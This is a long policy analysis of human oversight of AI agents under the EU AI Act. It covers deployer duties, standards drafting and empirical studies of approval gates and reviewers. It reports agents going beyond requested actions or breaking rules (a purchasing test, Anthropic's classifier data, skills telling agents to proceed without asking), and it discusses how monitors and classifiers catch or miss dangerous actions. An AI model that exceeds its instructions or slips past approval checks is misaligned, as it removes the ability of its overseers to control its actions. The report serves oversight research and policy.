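The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must take appropriate measures to use the system according to its instructions, and must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and alert the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

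The AI Act requires the provider to design oversight measures and describe the ones the deployer should carry out, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it doesn't require the deployer to carry them out. They say the deployer's general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. They describe the duty to monitor as passive observation, with suspension if a risk appears. The deployer's only explicit duty on oversight is to assign it to competent people.

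If they are right, a software firm could sell an AI recruitment agent with instructions for a person to check 50 rejected applications a week, and an employer could appoint a well-trained recruiter who never checked any.

The text of Article 26 supports a stricter reading. The deployer must take "technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it follows the instructions. If the weekly check is in the instructions, an employer that skips it isn't following them. The article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording would make little sense if the deployer could choose not to implement those measures. Article 14 also refers to measures that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer".

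The stricter reading seems better, but it makes the deployer's duty only as strong as the instructions. If the software firm writes that a person should "review results as appropriate", the employer can comply by doing very little. The firm has some reason to be vague, since demanding instructions make its product more expensive to use. Gardhouse and colleagues are therefore right to worry about the result, even if they understate the duty.

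The European Commission may settle the question. The Omnibus text lists Article 26 among the subjects of its guidelines, and in November 2025 the Commission said it was preparing guidance on the duties of providers and deployers under the AI Act. Until that guidance appears, a careful builder would write instructions that somebody could check, with a number of cases, a named role and a deadline. AWS's security practice already includes some of these details, such as time limits and a named reviewer, so a builder could copy much of it into the instructions for a deployer.

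The dispute matters less for an employer that builds and runs its own agent, because as the AI Act provider it would have to design effective oversight, and as the deployer it would have to assign competent people to carry it out. But it would also be writing the instructions for itself, with no outside customer to complain if they were too vague.

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Article 14 assumes that overseers can learn what a system does well and badly. This is harder if an agent's behaviour drifts during use, which can happen when it stores memories, learns from feedback or adjusts to the results of its earlier actions. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act".

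An agent is harder to oversee when changes in its behaviour are "untraceable". Suppose the recruitment agent remembers which applicants the manager chose to interview and, over six months, begins to favour graduates of two universities. If its records show what it remembered and how its scores changed, a recruiter can notice the trend and correct it. Without such records, the recruiter is relying on an outdated description of the agent and can't properly understand its limits or interpret its scores.

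Drift also raises a question about the agent's legal status. The Act allows for systems that adapt after release, but a "substantial modification" can create new duties and even make the organisation that modified the system its provider under the Act. Nannini and colleagues identify the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as a particular problem for agents. An employer needs to be able to trace the changes to tell whether its agent has crossed that boundary.

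The paper's conclusion is a legal argument that no court or regulator has tested. The paper came out in April 2026, before the Omnibus became law, but the Omnibus didn't change Article 14, so it doesn't weaken the argument about oversight.

AWS's guidance would catch only some drift. Its rules for approving changes to an agent cover new instructions, tools and models, all of which a developer introduces. A preference that the agent picks up from its own memory would not go through those approvals. AWS's anomaly detection might flag an agent that suddenly read ten times as many files, but a slow shift in scores could look normal every day.

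Nannini and colleagues say an AI Act provider's first task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Microsoft's central registry is a good start, but it doesn't list the people affected. An employer that added them would have a reason to compare the agent's scores across groups of applicants each month, which would reveal this kind of drift more directly than tracking how many files the agent opens.

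## How private guidance passes into standards, audits and contracts

A cloud provider's advice on approval gates is not binding by itself. It gains force when a standards committee, an auditor or an insurer adopts it, or when a judge uses it to decide what a careful company would have done. All these routes are open, but for most there seems to be no documented case of a cloud provider's guidance on agents being adopted or used this way.

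### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

In Europe, the route with the greatest legal effect is the harmonised standard. In early 2026 the European Commission explained the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks a European standards body to write the standard. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, in 2023, and sent an amended request in 2025.
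2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. Commission officials attend its meetings but have no vote.
3. The national bodies invite public comments on the draft and vote on it. This stage is called the enquiry.
4. The national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request.
6. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

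Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity. A software firm selling a recruitment agent would otherwise have to work out what "effective" oversight means and defend its answer to a regulator. If the firm follows a cited standard, the regulator starts by assuming that the agent meets the parts of Article 14 that the standard covers. Firms may still show compliance in another way, but most will probably follow the standard because it is easier. If a cloud provider got its version of an approval gate into such a standard, it would influence firms that had never read its guidance.

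No harmonised standard on human oversight exists yet. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286, a harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

AWS's advice would need a lot of rewriting to pass the Commission's checks. Under the checklist, wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. "High-risk actions need approval" fails on both counts if the builder decides what is high-risk. Requirements must also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. A rule that the business owner must approve any increase in an agent's autonomy might therefore not qualify, however sensible it is.

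The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an established international standard for managing AI within organisations, could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that the standard was unsuitable, partly because the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's.

### The draft on human oversight

The draft prEN 18229-1 used to cover human oversight together with logging and transparency. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, still lists that scope, with a comment period that closed in November 2024. The committee has since divided the work. In March 2026, ISS registered a third part on transparency and human oversight (ISS, 2026), and by August that part covered only human oversight.

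prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging. It went out for enquiry in May 2026, according to the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Approval gates fall under prEN 18229-3, which Germany's standards body published on 7 August, taking comments until 7 October. No result of the enquiry seems to be public, and neither draft yet gives a presumption of conformity.

The oversight draft costs at least €105.20 in Germany. In the UK, people can read it online to comment on it, and the page for BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* showed four comments. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is free and shows how the committee has organised the subject.

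The draft has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The second resembles AWS's notify tier, but none of the three is named for approval before an action. The closest heading is in the part on remote biometric identification, where the system must technically prevent the use of unreviewed results. That fits Article 14, which requires prior confirmation only for such systems.

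Other headings cover matters that AWS neglects. One covers specifying oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and another covers testing for automation bias, where AWS mostly recommends watching for signs of fatigue. A further clause covers what to do when a person can't technically intervene in real time, which could matter a lot for fast agents.

None of the draft standard's headings mentions agents. The clauses beneath them might, but the draft's stated scope is AI systems in general, in any sector, so it would cover agents too. If the final version keeps this structure, a builder who had copied AWS's approve tier would meet part of the standard. The builder would still have to write instructions for the deployer and probably test reviewers for automation bias.

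### The decision to speed up drafting

The standards were so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure in October 2025. They asked for a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the measures exceptional and temporary, and says the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The human oversight standard now looks unlikely to meet that date, since comments closed only in October.

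CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that some committee members objected, warning that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus, the principle standards bodies rely on, and could have serious unintended consequences. Supporters answered that outsiders could still comment because the public enquiry remained.

That answer is weaker than it sounds, because when a draft skips the formal vote, the committee leaves the comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. Suppose a trade union points out that the draft on human oversight doesn't suit an agent that takes a hundred actions a minute. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the first published version could keep the fault, and companies could rely on it for a presumption of conformity until the next version. The national bodies can prevent this by voting against the draft, but that would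 delay the standard again.

An earlier decision may have affected agents more directly. On 30 September 2025 the boards stopped registering new proposals that weren't linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause lasts until the committee has dealt with the comments on the standards the Commission asked for. Anyone who wanted a separate European standard for agents would probably have had to wait while AWS, Microsoft and Google published most of their guidance on agents.

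### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched for people who said online that they belonged to it, often on LinkedIn. It found 143, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
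| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft had four current employees among the members identified, Amazon two and Google at least one, together about 5%. IBM and Huawei had four each. The count leaves out members who don't advertise their role, so the true shares could be quite different.

The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that in a survey begun in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't see how many members replied or how the survey classified them. A consultant who advises technology companies might count as independent in one tally and as industry in the other. Two months before the survey, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe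 Observatory that industry was still the majority.

Complaints about the balance of standards committees come from industry as well as from campaigners. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists an imbalance of participation and influence among the committees' problems. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of Germany's AI industry association.

Counting participants is a poor way to measure influence over standards. A company with offices in several countries can join each country's standards body and send people through all of them. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafters begin with an empty page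 and an open call for contributions, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame."

This is the most plausible way for cloud guidance to enter a European standard. AWS already has 150 written practices for agents, with examples and risk ratings, while a trade union would have to start from nothing. An employee who submitted a page of them would save the committee weeks of work. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, said that many participants prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. The guidance in AWS's lens is written as best practice. But none of these accounts mentions anyone submitting a cloud provider's advice on agents, and Gardhouse and colleagues write only that industry's involvement "could" dilute the limits placed on agents.

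Groups representing small firms and consumers provide some counterweight. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group, including the one responsible for human oversight. The Commission helps to fund such groups. On average it gives ANEC €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, though these sums cover all their standards work, not just AI.

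### The Ombudsman's case

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy of the process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name the clients they represent.

The Commission replied that it doesn't hold the experts' affiliations. The committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites the finished version, so a 2024 court ruling that gave the public access to harmonised standards doesn't extend to minutes. It declined to apply its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, saying they would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise.

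CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public, through a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. But their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what without consent.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important questions about transparency remained, given the standards' legal status and their possible effect on fundamental rights (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). She closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration and concluding that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). But she suggested ways for the Commission to press the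 standards bodies to be more open.

The secrecy currently makes it very hard to find out whether cloud guidance has shaped the draft on human oversight. If an Amazon employee had proposed AWS's tiers to the working group, the evidence of the proposal, and of whether the group accepted it, would be in the confidential minutes and written contributions. The law may change, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which OpenForum Europe welcomed (Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

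### International standards and NIST

Companies can also work through the international bodies ISO and IEC, whose standards often supply the technical content of European ones. Under a 1991 agreement, ISO and CEN avoid writing the same standard twice. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of logging, where the international standard sets out the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act. An international draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was open for comment in Germany until February 2026 (DIN, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025). The draft offers guidance, so a European standard that borrowed from it would have to turn advice into requirements. There is no public sign that cloud guidance on agents has entered the draft.

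In the US, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. Its known outputs are mostly preparatory and include the request for advice on securing agents, the summary of the replies, and a paper proposing a project on how to identify agents and control what they can access. None of these requires an approval gate.

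AWS answered the request and published an account of its answer. This documents a cloud provider offering its views on agents to a standards body, but not the body adopting them. Adoption would matter even though NIST's standards are mostly voluntary, because US federal agencies have to apply its catalogue of security controls to their own systems. In 2025 NIST proposed versions of those controls for single agents and for groups of agents. If these versions included approval gates, agencies would probably start asking suppliers for them too.

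### Courts and the state of the art

Under Article 8 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the requirements can become stricter as technology improves. If every large platform offered a way to hold an agent's action until a person had approved it, a company would struggle to argue that such a control was impossible. The cloud providers' products and documents could then serve as evidence of what was achievable, even if no committee had adopted them. No regulator can have used Article 8 in this way yet, because the duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect.

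US negligence law has a similar idea, best known from the case of the tug T.J. Hooper. In March 1928 the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of the two tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

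Under this case, a company that builds an agent can't excuse the agent's disastrous payment by showing that competitors' agents also paid without approval. Breaking AWS's advice doesn't prove negligence either, since a court decides for itself what reasonable care required. But the advice could show that the danger was known and that a remedy was available, as the radios were.

The comparison is imperfect because a radio was cheap and needed little attention once on board, whereas an approval gate keeps using reviewers' time. A court might well expect an approval gate for a £50,000 payment but not for a text message. AWS's two approval practices also conflict on low-risk changes, so each side could quote the lens in its favour.

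No court seems to have used cloud guidance on approval gates to decide a negligence claim. In the nearest well-known case, a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot gave information but took no action, and the tribunal didn't rely on any cloud provider's advice.

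### Audits, procurement and insurance

AWS has already turned some of its advice into an audit tool. In late 2023, before it published its guidance on agents, it added a set of best practices for generative AI to Audit Manager, a service that collects evidence about a customer's systems. This shows that turning guidance into an audit tool takes little work. An auditor who wants a checklist for agents could start with the Agentic AI Lens.

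Large buyers often send suppliers security questionnaires. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose members include the big cloud providers, published a catalogue of AI controls in 2025 with a matching questionnaire. A question such as "Does a person approve high-risk actions?" could spread quickly this way. If a supplier answers "yes" and the buyer attaches the answers to the contract, removing the approval step could be a breach. This path is plausible, but there is no well-documented contract dispute over an agent's approval step.

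In 2025 a procurement network supported by the European Commission issued revised model clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk AI. The section on human oversight follows the AI Act rather than a cloud provider's framework, so a city that used it would take its contract terms from the law more than two years before the Act's duties apply.

Insurance offers a precedent for computer security advice passing into contracts. For years, experts recommended multi-factor authentication, in which users need a second proof of identity, such as a code, as well as a password. Insurers then began asking about it on application forms. One manufacturer, International Control Services, told the US insurer Travelers that it used such checks. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company had protected only its firewall in this way. Travelers sued in 2022 to cancel the policy, and the company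 agreed.

The same could happen with approval gates, as insurers have begun to tie cover for agents to a list of controls. The company behind AIUC-1, the certification standard for agents, also offers insurance linked to audits against it. But that list is AIUC's own, and there seems to be no public case of an insurer refusing a claim because a builder ignored AWS's, Microsoft's or Google's advice on approval.

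### How Purview turns the AI Act into a list of controls

Microsoft's Purview Compliance Manager, which customers can already use, combines private guidance with public law. It contains templates for many laws and standards, including the AI Act. A customer who chooses the AI Act gets a list of controls, each with actions that would help to meet it. A manager assigns an action to a colleague. Once the colleague has done the work, uploaded the evidence and marked the action as complete, the customer's compliance score goes up.

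For an employer with a recruitment agent, this is much easier to use than the text of the Act. But Microsoft has had to decide what "effective" oversight means in practice, and many customers will treat that decision as the law. The score also rises as tasks are completed, so an employer could raise it by uploading its policy on reviewing rejected applicants and marking the action as done, even if its recruiters never looked at a rejected application. Microsoft says its recommendations don't guarantee compliance, but a manager who sees a high score may forget that.

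Microsoft's scoring could also affect what customers do first. In its published scheme, a mandatory action that prevents a problem earns 27 points, and one that detects a problem earns three. If Microsoft classed an approval gate as preventive and a check on reviewers' attention as detective, the gate would count nine times as much. AWS's risk ratings similarly give more weight to the gate than to the person operating it.

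The translation of law into controls is well documented, but there is no public example of an auditor or regulator accepting a Purview assessment as evidence that people properly oversaw an agent. Regulators can't yet do so under Article 14, but a company's own auditors could.

### Who influenced whom

The dates rule out one possibility. The cloud providers' guidance on agents can't have shaped Article 14, because the article is older.

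| Date | Text | Human oversight in it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal for the AI Act | An article on human oversight |
| May 2023 | Commission's first request for standards | One of the ten subjects |
| July 2024 | AI Act, as published | Article 14 in its present form |
| November 2024 | Early prEN 18229-1, close of comments | Covered with logging and transparency |
| November 2025 | AWS's updated Generative AI Lens | A new section on agents |
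| December 2025 | Microsoft's agent adoption guidance | Ownership, monitoring and shutdown plans |
| Probably 2026 | AWS's Agentic AI Lens | Tiers and approval rules |
| August 2026 | prEN 18229-3 | Separate draft on human oversight |

The companies may have influenced the Act by lobbying, but that is separate from publishing guidance. Going by the dates, the guidance could have influenced prEN 18229-3, which the committee released after AWS, Microsoft and Google had all published theirs. But the committee had been working on the subject since at least 2024, so it didn't need the guidance to start.

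The draft's wording is more informative than the dates. Its headings use Article 14's terms "disregard", "override", "reverse", "safe state" and "automation bias". None of them use AWS's characteristic terms, such as "human-in-the-loop" and "trust grant". On this evidence, the draft follows the law. The text under the headings could still contain borrowed detail, so the evidence is stronger for the draft's structure than for its individual clauses.

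It is harder to tell whether AWS's guidance is also based on the law. AWS clearly had compliance in mind, since it wrote that its approval records would satisfy compliance requirements, but its tiers don't resemble Article 14 much. If AWS had started from Article 14, it would probably have written more about rejected applicants and less about stolen credentials. The Purview template is the clearest case of guidance based on the law, since Microsoft built it from the Act.

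Similar ideas can also come from a common source. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in a report on undersea robots. At one level, the computer acts only if a person approves. At a higher one, it acts and then has to tell the person, and at the highest it acts without involving anyone. These three levels roughly match AWS's approve, notify and autonomous tiers. When a cloud provider and a regulator both recommend approval for dangerous actions, they may both have drawn on this earlier work.

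The best evidence of influence from the cloud providers comes from Singapore, where IMDA acknowledged their help with its framework for agents and listed some of their guidance as further reading. There is no comparable evidence for JTC 21. The acknowledgment doesn't prove that IMDA took any particular rule from the providers, and its advice on reviewers goes further than theirs. The framework gives the companies' ideas official approval, but it is voluntary, so it doesn't make them binding.

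In Europe, the final version of prEN 18229-3 will provide a better test of the cloud providers' influence. That influence will look much more likely if the standard gains a category for approving actions in advance, with limits and exceptions like AWS's. If the standard keeps to the terms of Article 14, companies that want a presumption of conformity will have to adapt AWS's tiers to it.

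## What builders and human reviewers do in practice

Most developers in a 2026 survey said they require approval or a warning before an agent does something risky, but no study has shown that cloud providers' guidance is the reason. In two experiments from 2026, people who had to approve or refuse each action still allowed between 40% and 86% of the actions they should have refused.

Most of this evidence concerns coding agents. People who supervise an agent that books repairs or pays invoices may behave differently.

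### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Many already did some of what AWS recommends:

| Practice | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Require approval or warnings before risky actions | 63% |
| Restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| Require extra human review of high-risk changes | 50% |
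| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |

The low figure for logging matters because a team with an approval gate but no log can't check whether its reviewers are paying attention.

Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Careful code review doesn't make up for this, because an action can do damage that never appears in the code.

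Knowing about the dangers of agents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and become more casual. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

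In the survey, Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, including testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. Tiered oversight instead assumes that autonomy depends on what the agent is doing. The survey didn't test tiers directly, because one kind of work can include both harmless and dangerous actions. But it suggests that if a company lets its staff set their own approval rules, the rules will vary a lot from one person to the next.

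The respondents were volunteers, and Wu and colleagues didn't try to make them representative. They discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, many because the respondent finished implausibly fast. The answers are self-reported, and few people like to admit carelessness, so careless approval may be more common than reported.

Surveys by consultancies and vendors cover more companies but are less useful here. McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, found in mid-2025 that 62% of 1,993 respondents worked for organisations that were at least experimenting with agents. Those organisations might need approval gates, but the figure doesn't show how many have them.

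### What products and published instructions show

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, mostly from public information. Three agents that developers run from a command line asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments and logins. Six business platforms, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise, could run agents that started in response to an event, such as a new email, and finished the task with nobody involved.

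Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. For 12 agents, Staufer and colleagues found either no usage monitoring or only a notice that the user had reached a limit.

The index describes what products offer, not what customers do with them. A bank might add an approval gate to every agent it builds in Copilot Studio, and the index wouldn't show it. Some companies may also have controls they haven't documented.

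Code repositories show more directly what builders write. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied 1.53 million agent skills from public repositories. A skill is a reusable file of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs it. Sanko and Tian estimate that about 88,000 skills, or one in 17, contain an instruction that loosens human oversight, such as telling the agent to go ahead without asking. About 70% of these instructions apply in all circumstances, not just in a test environment.

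Instructions that tighten oversight are more common than ones that loosen it. Sanko and Tian labelled a sample of passages containing words that often relate to oversight, and found that about 36% tightened it and 13% loosened it. The estimate of 88,000 is rough, because it relies on software that found only 61% of the loosening passages in a test. The repositories also don't show how often anyone uses a given skill.

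These findings support AWS's advice to enforce approval outside the model. If the housing organisation's only safeguard is an instruction for its repair agent to ask before booking, a skill that includes an instruction to book without asking could override it.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how reliably models follow a rule that exists only in their instructions. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated only that the regulation required a certified supplier, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions also mentioned a small fine that the company was unlikely to have to pay, one model's compliance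 fell from 100% to 34%. Across the wordings and fines tested, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the least compliant model to 89.5% for the most compliant.

Most of the 12 models were openly available ones, and stronger models now exist, so the exact rates may be out of date. The rule tested was also about suppliers, not approval. But a builder can't assume a model will follow an approval rule just because it did so in a simple test.

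### How to find out whether the guidance matters

None of these studies isolates the effect of a cloud provider's guidance. A developer who requires approval for deletions may have read AWS's lens, kept a platform default, followed an employer's policy or learned from losing files in the past. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have independently arrived at similar forms of structured oversight, and builders could have done so too.

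Microsoft reports that its own IT department goes beyond the guidance in its public governance article. Some agents built by employees there can be shared only to a limited extent until they pass a risk review. Owners must also confirm periodically that they still need an agent. This is Microsoft's own account, and it concerns the approval of agents, not of individual actions.

A cloud provider could run a much better test. AWS, for example, could randomly divide new agent projects into two groups and show builders in one group a short version of its approval practices when they connected a tool that could change data. Both groups would keep the same default settings. After three months, AWS would compare the share of projects in each group that had an approval gate on payments, deletions and external messages. With about 1,000 projects per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting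 a rise from 30% to 36%.

A third group could get a stricter default but no advice, which would show whether the advice or the default had more effect. AWS could test the gates by occasionally sending reviewers, with their customers' permission, a fake request that they should refuse. An outside researcher should publish the results whatever they show, since AWS would have an interest in favorable ones.

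### How often people approve

The largest published figures on approval come from Anthropic. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. In an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions. Wu and colleagues report that experienced users did so more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

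A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since most requests are harmless. If 98 of 100 requests are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 98, almost as many as a reviewer who approves everything. A manager who checks only the approval rate can't tell the two reviewers apart.

A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with than single commands do, but the gap shows that these users are willing to refuse. When reviewing a plan, they also see the whole task at once, before the agent has started and while changing course is easy.

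*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the approval prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains. These figures can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without damage.

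### Two experiments on approval

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

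Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

| Who decided | Participants | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved or refused every action | 34 | 40% |
| An AI model passed some actions and sent the rest to the participant | 44 | 46% |
| The participant set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 60% |

In the second group, the model sent the participant all seven unrequested actions and three that the task required. People still approved nearly half of the unrequested ones.

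The third group did worst, even though its participants had written their own rules. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. They may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't confirm this. Yan also assigned some late recruits to this group instead of placing them at random.

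The headline figures slightly understate how well the participants did. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved and many people would welcome. Excluding that call, the first group approved 32% of the unrequested actions. The participants also had no real money or privacy at stake, so they may have taken less care than they would in real life.

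Anthropic ran a larger experiment, with a much worse result. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, apparently partly because of fatigue.

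Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI system that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding a typical tester to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results. It used them to justify making automatic checking the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, and it says business customers who use the feature produce about 25% more code changes. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic separately found serious unrequested harm more often in manually approved sessions (6.3%) than in automatically checked ones (2.4%). That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covered only sessions that a safety system had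 already flagged, and users could choose their mode.

The classifier's results were weaker in Anthropic's earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

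Neither experiment tested trained staff who review requests as their main job. A compliance officer who checks ten releases of patient data a day might do much better than a developer who wants to get on with coding. On the other hand, reviewers might do worse with a boss waiting for the agent to finish, a pressure that participants in both experiments did not face.

### Why reviewers miss harmful actions

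The usual explanations are automation bias and approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after seeing too many. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes much of this to the design of agents. It argues that developers build agents around the agent's own process and measure success by speed and accuracy, which leaves the user to pursue a goal, check each step and foresee the consequences all at once.

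The paper also discusses anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. At most approval gates, the reviewer sees the proposed action first and then looks for reasons to refuse it. A builder could reverse this order for a few important decisions, for example by having a recruiter choose ten candidates from a sample of applications before seeing how the agent ranked them. This would take too long for routine work such as a thousand address changes.

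More concrete information may help too. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types of action without close review. Careful people may be more likely to read diffs, so the diffs themselves may not have caused the difference. But the result is consistent with AWS's warning against showing reviewers only the proposed action.

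The Singapore Consensus describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. In their replies to NIST's consultation, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

### What review costs and what it catches

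The share of agent actions sent for human review affects how many reviewers a company needs. Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, and a classifier sends 5% of them to a person. At three minutes each, those 100 reviews take five hours. If the classifier sends 20%, the 400 reviews take 20 hours, more than two people can complete in an eight-hour day.

Suppose two of the 2,000 actions each day are harmful. The classifier flags 90% of harmful actions, so on average 1.8 reach a reviewer. If reviewers catch 60% of those, they stop about 1.1 and approve about 0.7. The classifier misses another 0.2, so about 0.9 harmful actions go through each day, most of them because a reviewer approved them.

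These figures are illustrative, but the experiments provide some measured rates to put in place of the 60%:

| Share of flagged harmful actions that reviewers catch | Stopped per day | Go through per day |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (assumed) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 54% (Yan's second group) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
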